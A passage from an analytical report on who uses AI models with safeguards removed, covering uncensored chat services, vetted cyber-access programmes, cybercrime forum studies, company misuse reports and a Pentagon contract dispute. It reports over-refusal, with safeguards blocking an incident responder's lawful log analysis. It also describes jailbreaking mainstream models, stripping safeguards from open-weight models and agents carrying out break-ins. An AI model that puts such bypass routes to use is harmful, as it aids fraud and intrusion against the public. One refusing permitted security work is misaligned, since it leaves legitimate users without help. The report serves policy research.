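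The 52 per cent figure is also out of date, because it describes the middle of 2025, when coding agents were less common. By September 2026, coding tools and general agents dominated the list of top applications in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026). If role-play stayed constant while all other use of open models grew tenfold, role-play's share would fall from 52 to about 10 per cent.

Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter has a limited range of models and customers, and that its figures overrepresent models that developers can't easily buy access to elsewhere. The figures also exclude people who run models at home, who are the most relevant to the claim. But the study shows that a large group of paying customers used open models for entertainment, at least in 2025, and some of them would have a lawful reason to prefer fewer refusals.

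### Companies that sell unrestricted chat

Some businesses now sell such models openly, which makes part of the lawful demand easier to see. The largest appears to be Venice.ai, founded in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) reports the company's claims that it has more than 3.5 million registered users and became profitable in the first quarter of 2026. Venice removes many of the content filters that other services use and says it keeps no record of what users type. It concedes that this raises questions about misuse, and says it has some safeguards against illegal activity.

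Not all of the 3.5 million registered users use unaligned models. Some may have registered once and never returned, and others may have come for privacy, which the company advertises as heavily as the lack of censorship. The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* notes that the service also offers closed models, which 10a Labs lists as including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. But if only one registered user in ten chose an uncensored model, that would be 350,000 people, and more than 175,000 of them would have to be offenders for criminals to be the majority of that group. That seems unlikely for a business that advertises to the general public, though nobody outside the company can check.

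Venice.ai also supplies altered models to others. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model from an independent developer who had already made many, and other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face. On GitHub, 77 projects use either this model or the company's paid service. They include general chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of a well-known criminal chatbot. Venice.ai's products evidently reach both lawful customers and people who want to look like criminals, whether or not they are.

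Another seller offers a model closer to the frontier. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Palo Alto startup that on August 31, 2026, launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards, within weeks of the original's release. Customers who want an altered model of this size no longer have to rent and set up the machines themselves.

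The startup says on its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, that it serves "red teams" (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), content moderators, researchers who need artificial training data, and defence and government contractors. It also sells tools that let a company set its own rules for the model and record how employees use it. A business that sold mainly to criminals would have little use for such records, but a list of intended customers isn't evidence of who signs up.

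## Why do lawful users want fewer refusals, and can vetted access serve them?

Companies that sell unrestricted chat can only say whom they hope to attract, but some lawful users have publicly described what a model refused to do for them and what they used instead.

### Security staff and researchers

In July 2026 Hugging Face had to work out what OpenAI's agents had done on its servers. Its staff first sent the logs, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then analysed the logs with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. SANS, which trains security staff, expected heads of security to recognise the problem of blocked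 requests before any other part of the story.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work" because the skills used to find and fix a flaw can also be used to exploit it. Many people need those skills for lawful reasons, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced hacking capabilities.

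But Hugging Face didn't need a model with its safeguards removed. The model it named was the standard release of GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the model as running without safety restrictions, which presumably means without a provider's filters. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a commentary on the case, criticises the refusals but accepts that models should refuse to give detailed directions for self-harm or help with clearly criminal acts.

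People who study extremism, abuse or AI misuse sometimes need a model that refuses nothing, to find out what an offender could get from it. In April 2026 a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security demonstrated altered models to members of Congress, NPR reports. Sokhansanj also ran such models to measure how often they comply, as did Lin and colleagues. These researchers are an exception to the claim that only criminals would want such models, though there are probably few of them.

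### Fiction, sex and companionship

*Uncensored Models*, a 2023 essay by Eric Hartford, a software developer who works on such models, gives the example of a novel whose characters murder and torture. Many models won't help write it. Nobody seems to have counted the writers who turn to altered models for this reason. Most of them presumably can write a convincing poisoner without instructions for a working poison, but a developer can't simply exempt fiction, because people also disguise harmful requests as creative writing. NPR mentions users who get past safeguards by phrasing a request as a poem.

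There is more evidence about adults who want sexual content or companionship. In an October 2025 post quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had restricted ChatGPT out of concern for users' mental health. He conceded that this made the chatbot less useful or enjoyable for many people without mental health problems.

For *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) interviewed 18 developers and founders of uncensored services. One founder had started a site because a popular companion service did not allow certain conversations. The site charged $5 a month or more for its own chatbots and was earning more than $1 million a year about six months after launching them. If everyone paid the lowest price, $1 million a year would mean almost 17,000 subscribers. A disabled 56-year-old man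 with post-traumatic stress disorder, who used a different service, talked to his chatbot for three to six hours a day and said he slept better afterwards.

The founder's site also mixed lawful and disturbing uses. Its most popular scenarios were sexual role-play with child characters, and the founder did not moderate user-written scenarios. Six founders of other services told Weiss and Sternlicht that they had limited troubling scenarios or planned to. Their assurances are weak evidence of what they did, because they were answering a journalist who had just shown them damaging examples. Still, none argued that a service for adults had to permit everything.

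### The objection in principle

Some people object to the safeguards even when they have no particular use for a model without them. Hartford accepts that built-in alignment is good for general purposes, but complains that most open models learned theirs from ChatGPT and so tend to follow American popular culture and law, with what he sees as a progressive political bias. He thinks people with other values should be able to have models that suit them. He also appeals to ownership. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* quotes him as saying "It's my computer, it should do what I want."

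Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, made a similar case to NPR in 2026. He compares an AI model to a search engine and thinks any tool will have some criminal use. He finds it intellectually stifling that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. He also fears that giving only the powerful unrestricted models "will lock in power structures forever". Jeremy Howard (2023) warns in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that laws requiring strict licensing and surveillance of models would also concentrate power in unsustainable ways.

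The number of people who share these objections is unknown. A commenter on *Public-facing censorship is safety theater*, an EA Forum post, guesses that tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of centrists, conservatives and libertarians distrust technology companies' content rules as politically biased. The commenter admits to some exaggeration and cites no survey. People can also distrust a company's rules without going as far as installing a model that has none.

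Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, gives a reason to doubt the comparison with a search engine. In the altered models he has seen, a cheerful persona may praise the user's idea of building a bomb, and he worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact. A search engine may return the same facts, but without the praise. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit group, reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack.

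Child-protection researchers have a similar worry. Paul Bleakley, who studies the online sexual abuse of minors, told Weiss and Sternlicht that chatbots with child personas could lead to real abuse by "lowering the bar of access". Jacob Appel, a psychiatric ethicist, was reluctant to regulate the industry because such chatbots might protect real children by giving offenders a substitute. He added that it was too soon for firm conclusions.

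The argument from ownership is strongest when the owner bears the consequences, as the novelist at home does. It doesn't give the owner a right to harm others, just as owning a car doesn't give a driver the right to run people over. The argument about power is harder to dismiss, because companies and governments do have less restricted models than the public can get. But giving everyone an unrestricted model would also give one to fraudsters, and ordinary people using an altered open-weight model would still be months behind the companies.

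### No limits, or one limit fewer?

There seems to be no survey of how many limits users of altered models want lifted. The cases above suggest that most lawful users want only one or two lifted. An incident responder wants a model that will read malware, and an adult who wants erotica doesn't need help with fraud. Even Hartford argues for an unaligned model partly because people could build whatever alignment they choose on top of it.

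This partly supports the claim, which concerns "fully" unaligned models. Perhaps only criminals, some researchers and a few people with strong principles want a model that refuses nothing. But people who want one limit lifted often end up with a model that has hardly any, because software that removes safeguards usually removes all the refusals it can.

Suppose an uncensored model has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are criminals, 50 object to all limits, and 850 want one limit lifted. Criminals make up 10 per cent. If developers offered the 850 something that suited them better and all of them left, criminals would be 100 of the remaining 150 users, or 67 per cent. If only half left, the figure would be about 17 per cent. Criminals would become a majority only if more than 800 of the 850, or 94 per cent, left.

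These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real users. The claim that criminal and unregulated actors would be the main users becomes more accurate as lawful users get better alternatives, so whether it is true depends partly on what developers sell.

### Vetted access for security work

With vetted access, a developer checks a user's identity and purpose before providing a less restricted model. If lawful users mostly want one limit lifted, this could meet their needs without giving criminals the same access.

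Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* began in April 2026, giving Claude Mythos Preview to Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other launch partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose partners whose software matters to many others, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The roughly 200 participants were at most 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic expected to need such capabilities. But Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

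In October, Anthropic merged the project with a second scheme that had given vetted security teams access to other Claude models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides users into three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work unlocked | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | No default limit | Two days |
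| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations only | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and flight software | 25 | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the top tier, but even approved users don't get a fully unaligned model. The programme loosens only the hacking safeguards, not those in other fields such as biology. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose, and it warns approved users to expect some mistaken refusals.

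Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026, come close to the fair test of the safety premium proposed earlier, in which two models differ only in what they refuse. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they cost the same, but only Fable has the safeguards for hacking and biology. Approved security and life-science users can get Mythos, while an organisation doing general software work has no way to apply. Because buyers can't choose freely between the two, their purchases don't show how much they value the safeguards. Applications for the Red Team tier give a hint, since these applicants will accept background checks and monitoring to get fewer refusals of one kind. Anthropic says that high demand for the tier has pushed reviews past the two-week target.

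OpenAI started its own programme in February 2026 and says it was expanding it in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), members who pass an identity check get existing models with fewer refusals on security work. Those who pass further checks can ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less and can also examine compiled programs without their source code.

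OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak, and its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, while Daybreak Red adds break-in tests and is open only to "trusted customer partners", according to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks applicants for extra identification and a professional reason, but says these checks won't prevent all misuse. Members must still follow the usage policies, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that stealing data and creating malware remain forbidden.

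A developer can also provide the capability without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, from August 2026, announced that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for flaws and suggests repairs. The product may be enough for a company that only wants safer software, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face read an attacker's logs.

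### Who is left out

An independent researcher can join Anthropic's Defense tier by providing a passport and perhaps a selfie, but can't join the Red Team tier, however skilled. A small testing firm can join if it holds a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. Otherwise it must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. A firm that joins needs separate approval to work for clients. Anthropic doesn't yet allow approved firms to build products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

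Users outside the United States also can't be sure of getting or keeping access. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later received permission to restore Mythos to selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Until October, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some vetted American organisations, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. By contrast, nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a foreign security team has already downloaded.

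Vetted access poorly serves people who want privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade, in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without their filters. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data, although some organisations have exemptions, and OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models for customers who want no data kept. Hugging Face, by contrast, valued that no stolen credentials left its own systems. But privacy alone isn't a reason to want an unaligned model, because an ordinary open-weight model with its safeguards intact is just as private on the user's own machine.

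These programmes also don't help novelists, or extremism researchers whose work is unrelated to hacking. They can't satisfy Weidmann either, because a company, sometimes together with a government, still decides who deserves an unrestricted model, which is very close to the arrangement he fears.

### The adult mode that has not arrived

For adults who want sexual content, the equivalent of vetted access is an age check. In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, according to Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025). Altman promised it for December, but an OpenAI executive later moved it to the first quarter of 2026. By March the company had postponed it again without giving a date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia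 liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports no launch date as of September, with the existing restrictions still in place.

The plan would exclude minors and adults who can't or won't prove their age, and so far it has served nobody. One difficulty is that OpenAI would have to tell adults from children reliably and protect the children it identifies. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media in which the promised protections for teenagers did not work properly.

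The delay matters to whether criminal and unregulated actors would be the main users, because far more publishers of uncensored models mention erotic role-play than hacking. Vetted access has so far gone mainly to security professionals, who are useful to developers and easy to check against public registers. The larger lawful group is probably adults looking for entertainment or company, and many of them still have to use a less restricted service or an altered model.

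### Developers and government testers

Developers have the least restricted frontier models. They train helpful-only versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and need models with weakened safeguards to measure what someone could do after getting past the safeguards. Government testers have similar access. OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* reports that the company gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, to evaluate the model's hacking skills and safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested early versions of the company's filters against jailbreaks, before and after the models' release.

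GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses less but still refuses some things, so it isn't a helpful-only model. But most offenders can't get even a partly restricted version like this. If "frontier" and "fully unaligned" are both read strictly, the main users are therefore probably a small number of employees at AI companies and public institutes, and perhaps some military users. Supporters of the claim might point out that testers want these models only to make others safer. Even so, a law against all use of unaligned frontier models would have to exempt the people who check whether the public ones are safe.

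## Which AI models do criminals use?

Offenders can rarely get the least restricted frontier models. They can instead use a mainstream closed model within its limits, try to jailbreak one, or run an open-weight model on their own machines, with or without its safeguards. They can also pay for a criminal AI service, which is a chatbot or tool sold to offenders and usually built on another company's model.

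Unaligned models may appeal to criminals because they don't refuse requests, but the more criminals get by with mainstream models, the less likely they are to be the main users of unaligned ones. In an invented example, 10,000 offenders use AI and 20,000 law-abiding people use unaligned models. If one offender in ten uses an unaligned model, offenders make up about 5 per cent of the users of unaligned models. If every offender does, they make up a third.

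### Talk on open forums

The largest study of this question is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), by researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for product names such as Claude and Gemini and for general terms such as "prompt" and "model". They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025. Some of these threads presumably have little to do with AI, since words like "model" have other uses.

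The researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely. They drew 600 at random, half spread across forums and dates and half across subjects. A small language model picked the other 2,603 by looking for talk of coding or hacking with AI. These threads were longer and more detailed, but Hughes and colleagues warn that on their own they would have made AI-assisted coding look much more common than it was. The random threads showed what most people were doing. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

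Most of the AI products in use were mainstream. Experienced coders asked chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine, such as what an error message meant. Other people used AI to fill websites that earn money from advertising, write e-books, run social media bots, or produce messages and pictures for romance scams. Beginners who wanted to hack got little from AI and did better with the ready-made scripts circulating on the forums.

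Few of these tasks require a model without safeguards. A request for a logo or a program that sorts emails looks the same from a fraudster as from a shopkeeper, and a mainstream model will usually help both. The fraudster in the earlier example placed a value of $50,000 a year on the uses that a safer model refuses. Many real offenders would probably value them far less, because they can split a large job into parts that look harmless or already have a script for any part that looks harmful.

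Forum users showed a lot of interest in "Dark AI", their name for chatbots advertised as having no safeguards. Some were supposedly retrained on criminal material. Until late 2024, developers promoted new ones on most of the major forums, but the replies were mainly requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, and complaints that the code didn't work. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used these products to learn or to build working tools. The best-known product never came up in more than 25 threads at a time.

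Discussion of Dark AI has declined since early 2024. That spring, people who said they had developed one widely reported product complained about their press coverage and described the product as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said that it ran on an open model with 6 billion parameters and that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

Forum discussion largely moved from Dark AI to jailbreaking mainstream models, but jailbreaking also became harder. From late 2024, users complained that working jailbreaks were difficult to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models that they could run offline, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer can't update the copy. They found these models slow, demanding on hardware and much less useful than mainstream ones. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise critical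 of the AI industry, conclude that safeguards have made large-scale criminal use harder for beginners, even though a determined person can get around them.

### The first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 10, 2026, bringing the collection to 175,290 threads. The seven added months contributed more than 77,000 threads, about four-fifths as many as the previous three years. Some of this growth may not reflect more use of AI in crime, since forum members had been complaining for some time about waves of posts written by chatbots.

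The main change was that many more forum members began to use AI for coding. Like the legitimate software industry, they adopted Claude, and they used it mostly for the ordinary programming that any online business needs. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people who had finished a project complained that they couldn't make money from it. Jailbreaks became more elaborate as companies blocked the simple ones. Fraudsters also started cheating other forum members by selling them fake access to Claude.

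By mid-2026, forum members were relying on mainstream closed models more than before, while open-weight models were only months behind. But the evidence for 2026 is weaker. Of the 575 threads the researchers read for the update, 548 were picked by a language model, using the method that had exaggerated the amount of coding in the earlier sample. The move to Claude is probably real, since mentions of its name also rose rapidly in a simple keyword count, but coding may be a smaller part of forum members' AI use than the update suggests.

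Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), published the same July, gives a different impression. Researchers told Axios that the barriers to criminal use of AI were starting to fall, partly because open-weight models, which no company monitors, were approaching the hacking ability of closed ones. Underground markets were also selling jailbroken and custom models. The forum study covers what offenders talk about using rather than what they can get, so offenders may have better alternatives to closed models than they did a year ago and still not have switched to them.

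### Forums with more skilled members

Anyone can join the forums in the Cambridge archive, so they attract many beginners. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) uses a commercial collection that also covers forums that require an invitation or vetting. A search for discussions of AI and its malicious uses returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. The researchers kept 163 of them, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums. They judged that 32 per cent of the conversations showed high technical skill and 40 per cent showed low skill.

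The most common theme was the misuse of legal, mainstream products, which made up 24.4 per cent of the passages that the researchers labelled. About half of those passages were about jailbreaks. Criminal AI tools made up 22.8 per cent, but much of that discussion was sellers promoting products and possible buyers asking whether they worked. The table shows which mainstream models came up in the 61 threads that discussed legal products.

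| Model | Threads that mention it | Share of the 61 threads |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32 | 52% |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 28% |
| Claude | 12 | 20% |
| Grok | 11 | 18% |
| Gemini | 6 | 10% |
| Llama | 6 | 10% |
| Mistral | 5 | 8% |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have 50 of the 89 mentions in the table, and the open models DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral have 28. Open models therefore account for 31 per cent of the mentions, or 44 per cent if Grok is counted as open, as Dupont and colleagues do. The share of these offenders who ran altered models could be smaller, because someone who mentions DeepSeek may be using the company's own website, and the standard version of an open-weight model still has some safeguards.

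Posters who liked open models valued their looser restrictions and the privacy of running them at home more than their low cost. Others doubted that the models were good enough. One told people recommending open models that they would "never get even 1% of the speed, power and depth" of commercial models on a home gaming computer. That was an exaggeration even in June 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since.

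Neither study found much sign that offenders depend on models without safeguards. The studies used different archives and methods, and Hughes and colleagues note that the smaller one agrees well with theirs. Dupont and colleagues conclude that most offenders were still in a stage of "experimental curiosity" in early 2025, so later habits may differ from the ones they recorded.

### What the AI companies see

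A company that runs a closed model can see what offenders ask it to do, not only what they say about it to one another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind these operations included thieves, fraudsters, political activists and suspected state hackers.

Several of the thieves appear to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. They often gave Claude a general goal and let it work out the details of a network they didn't understand. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic has separately analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

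Many offenders steal access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and run their own work at the customer's expense. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks, and a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys. Anthropic found that the thieves in these cases had taken the keys from its customers and had not broken into Anthropic's own systems.

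There is now a busy market in stolen access. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that demand for stolen Gemini, Claude and coding-tool accounts had risen sharply and that average prices had more than doubled during 2026. Techzine reports that one large operation resold access at 40 to 60 per cent below the retail price. The November edition of Google's threat report describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents. These teams use far more computing power than a chatbot, which presumably makes stolen access more valuable.

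These prices are good evidence that people in the underground economy want mainstream models, since they could download an open-weight model for free instead. Not every buyer is planning another crime, however. Some may be ordinary users looking for a discount, or people in countries where the companies don't offer their services.

A Russian-speaking thief stole data from hotel-booking and financial companies, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. He tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. This is perhaps the clearest recorded case of a criminal seeking a frontier model. It partly fits the claim, because a model still in testing may have fewer safeguards than the public version, but Anthropic doesn't report that he was looking for fewer safeguards.

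The other offenders in the report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says that their safeguards greatly reduce the help an attacker can get from them. But Fable went on sale only in June 2026, so offenders had less than three months to try it during the period the report covers.

Company reports show that serious offenders use mainstream models and can do a lot with them, but not what share of offenders use closed models. Each company mainly sees how its own models are used, and none can see what people do with open-weight models they run privately. At least one group of state-linked hackers has done this to avoid monitoring, according to Techzine. Anthropic also says that it chose its cases because they were notable and new, and that they aren't typical misuse.

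### Criminal AI services

Sellers of criminal AI services advertise the lack of limits, which looks like the best evidence that offenders want unaligned models, but some of the products may not be what the sellers claim. Dupont and colleagues found 27 such products in 50 threads. Only six came up more than twice, and some appeared unfinished or vanished within months. Experienced forum members dismissed several of the best-known ones as scams or as ordinary chatbots with a jailbreak added.

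Other investigators have reached similar conclusions about what these services run on. In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that services claiming to have their own models relied on jailbroken commercial ones. This is consistent with ThreatDown's finding, mentioned earlier, that most of these services are resellers. A 2023 study cited by Hughes and colleagues traced 212 services to eight underlying services.

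Someone who pays for a chatbot advertised as unrestricted may be sending his requests to a mainstream company, which can block them or close the seller's account. In that case, it would be a mistake to count him as a user of an unaligned model, though he may believe he is one. His purchase still shows that he wants fewer refusals.

Buyers in this market have even more trouble judging quality than the lawful buyers discussed earlier, because they have no one to complain to when a seller cheats them. Anthropic describes a group that offered cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details to sell to other resellers. Some forum members also suspect that criminal services are police traps, or that their operators keep what customers type. A seller with a good unrestricted model would therefore struggle to convince buyers that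 it was real.

There is some demand for more expensive, private models. About 4 per cent of the passages that Dupont and colleagues labelled were offers to develop custom AI, and some developers offered to set up and host advanced models for customers who lacked the hardware or skill. One customer offered $120 an hour for this kind of help. These buyers fit the claim better than chatbot subscribers do, but there seem to be few of them, at least among people who advertise on forums.

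### Quality, cost and the risk of a ban

For an offender, a mainstream closed model is usually better at the work, but it comes with refusals, monitoring and the risk of a ban. The following rule, which is only an illustration, puts these on one scale. He does better with the closed model when:

(extra value of its work per day) × (days until a ban) > (price of an account) + (expected cost of being identified)

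The extra value is what a criminal gains by using the closed model instead of an open-weight one, after allowing for the requests the closed model refuses and the hardware the open-weight model needs. The last term is the probability that the company's records lead the police to him, multiplied by the harm he would suffer if they did.

One seller in the forum data offered stolen accounts on a $250-a-month plan for $80 each. Suppose an offender buys one and counts the risk of being identified as another $10 in costs. If a closed model earns him $100 a day and an open one would earn him $70, the account pays for itself if it lasts more than three days. If he only writes scam emails, which a small open model writes almost as well, the difference might be $5 a day, and the account would have to last more than 18 days. The figures for risk and earnings are invented.

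This may be why offenders keep using closed models even though jailbreaks often fail within a week, since a few days can be enough for difficult work. It also suggests that people who do simple, repetitive work have the most to gain from an open model, which need not be altered or the most capable. A standard model will write a polite email about an unpaid invoice if the request doesn't reveal that the invoice is fake.

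The more experienced offenders care a great deal about privacy. Those in the study by Dupont and colleagues assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic help the police. One advised others to think of every new chat as a visit to an investigator's office, but he meant that they should leave certain things out of their questions, not that they should stop using the models. Stolen accounts also reduce the risk, because the activity appears to come from the account's real owner.

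Offenders would have more reason to use open-weight models if these keep catching up with closed ones and if better monitoring of closed models leads to faster bans. Even then, some offenders would not need to remove the safeguards, since models such as GLM-5.2 already help with much hacking work without modification.

### Sexual abuse images and extremism

The claim is strongest for people who make sexual images of children, because the risk of using a closed image generator is very large for them. The companies that run these generators can check both requests and results, American law requires online services to report abuse material that they find, and a conviction can mean years in prison. A small gain in picture quality would not justify that risk. These offenders also can't disguise the task by splitting it into harmless parts, as a fraudster can, because the image itself is illegal.

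Abuse communities do appear to rely on altered models. Davy and Lundrigan's 2024 study of dark-web posts, cited by Hughes and colleagues, found that they were retraining open models to suit their own purposes and to get around the original restrictions. The main forum studies provide little evidence about this group. The Cambridge archive consists of cybercrime forums, and Dupont and colleagues deliberately excluded threads about making pornographic material or intimate images without consent. Their finding that offenders mostly discuss mainstream tools therefore doesn't extend to sexual images.

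This case supports only part of the claim, though. An image generator that runs on a home computer isn't a frontier model. Lawful hobbyists also retrain image models and trade the results, so offenders could depend on altered image models without being most of their users.

The evidence is more mixed for sexual images of adults made without their consent. In 2023 a forum member was selling fake nude pictures of any woman a customer chose, at $1 each or $40 for 50. Hughes and colleagues take such paid services as a sign that safeguards were working to some extent, since most customers evidently couldn't make the pictures themselves. But in early 2026 users of Grok, a mainstream image generator built into the social network X, made sexualised images of real people without any special skill. For a time, people who wanted to harass someone this way had no reason to look for an altered model,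 because a large company was offering a model with very few restrictions.

There is much less evidence about extremists, and there seems to be no study that counts which models they use. The only evidence for the pro-ISIS chat room case mentioned earlier is the member's own claim. Extremists planning an attack have strong reasons to avoid a monitored service, and they may need help with only a few questions, so a weaker model might be good enough. But they have to trust the answers, and small altered models are more likely to get technical details wrong.

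### What the silence of skilled offenders could hide

Forum posts are a poor guide to what the most skilled offenders do, because they have little to gain by explaining their methods to competitors and the police. Dupont and colleagues add that some posts come from undercover security analysts, who have to join in to keep their access. Nobody knows how many posts these analysts write.

Forum discussions may miss important activity. Hughes and colleagues found that, up to July 2026, forum users discussed AI agents mostly for dull administrative jobs and bots. During the same months, Anthropic was banning thieves whose agents carried out nearly every step of a break-in. Anthropic also concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", while the forum researchers find that AI mainly helps people who are already competent. Both may be right about the people they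 observe, since Anthropic chose its most striking cases and the forums are full of beginners.

Hughes and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the objection that successful offenders may keep quiet about their methods. On these forums, a method that works soon attracts people who sell, package or teach it, even if its inventors say nothing. If altered models had given offenders a real advantage, sellers would probably have advertised it. The researchers saw hardly any reviews describing success, although AI was a fashionable subject and a convincing demonstration would have brought its author customers and prestige. The argument is weaker for small groups that keep their tools to themselves, and some of the trade may have moved from forums to private chat channels.

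The criminals absent from the forums are also the most likely to use altered models. A well-funded gang can afford to rent the hardware for a large open-weight model and has the most to lose if a company reads its requests. Company reports omit the same people, because a company can describe only the offenders who used its service. Forum studies and company reports both suggest that criminals use mainstream models, but both could underestimate the use of altered ones.

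Estimates based on offenders who talk on forums or get caught by AI companies leave out silent offenders, and the size of the error depends on how many of them there are. For example, if 10 per cent of the visible offenders use altered models and 80 per cent of the silent ones do, the overall figure is 17 per cent when one offender in ten is silent and 45 per cent when half are. Police could narrow the range by recording which models they find on seized computers, since an altered model stored there would show up even if the suspect had never mentioned it.

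## Do governments and armed forces accept limits on the models they use?

States are hard to classify as either regulated or unregulated users. An army is a lawful user, but its government writes many of the rules it must obey and can exempt it from them. Some governments can also train their own models, in which case no supplier can set conditions. The best-documented test of what limits a state will accept is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

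### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction on how the military could use Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet handle autonomous warfare reliably and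 that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

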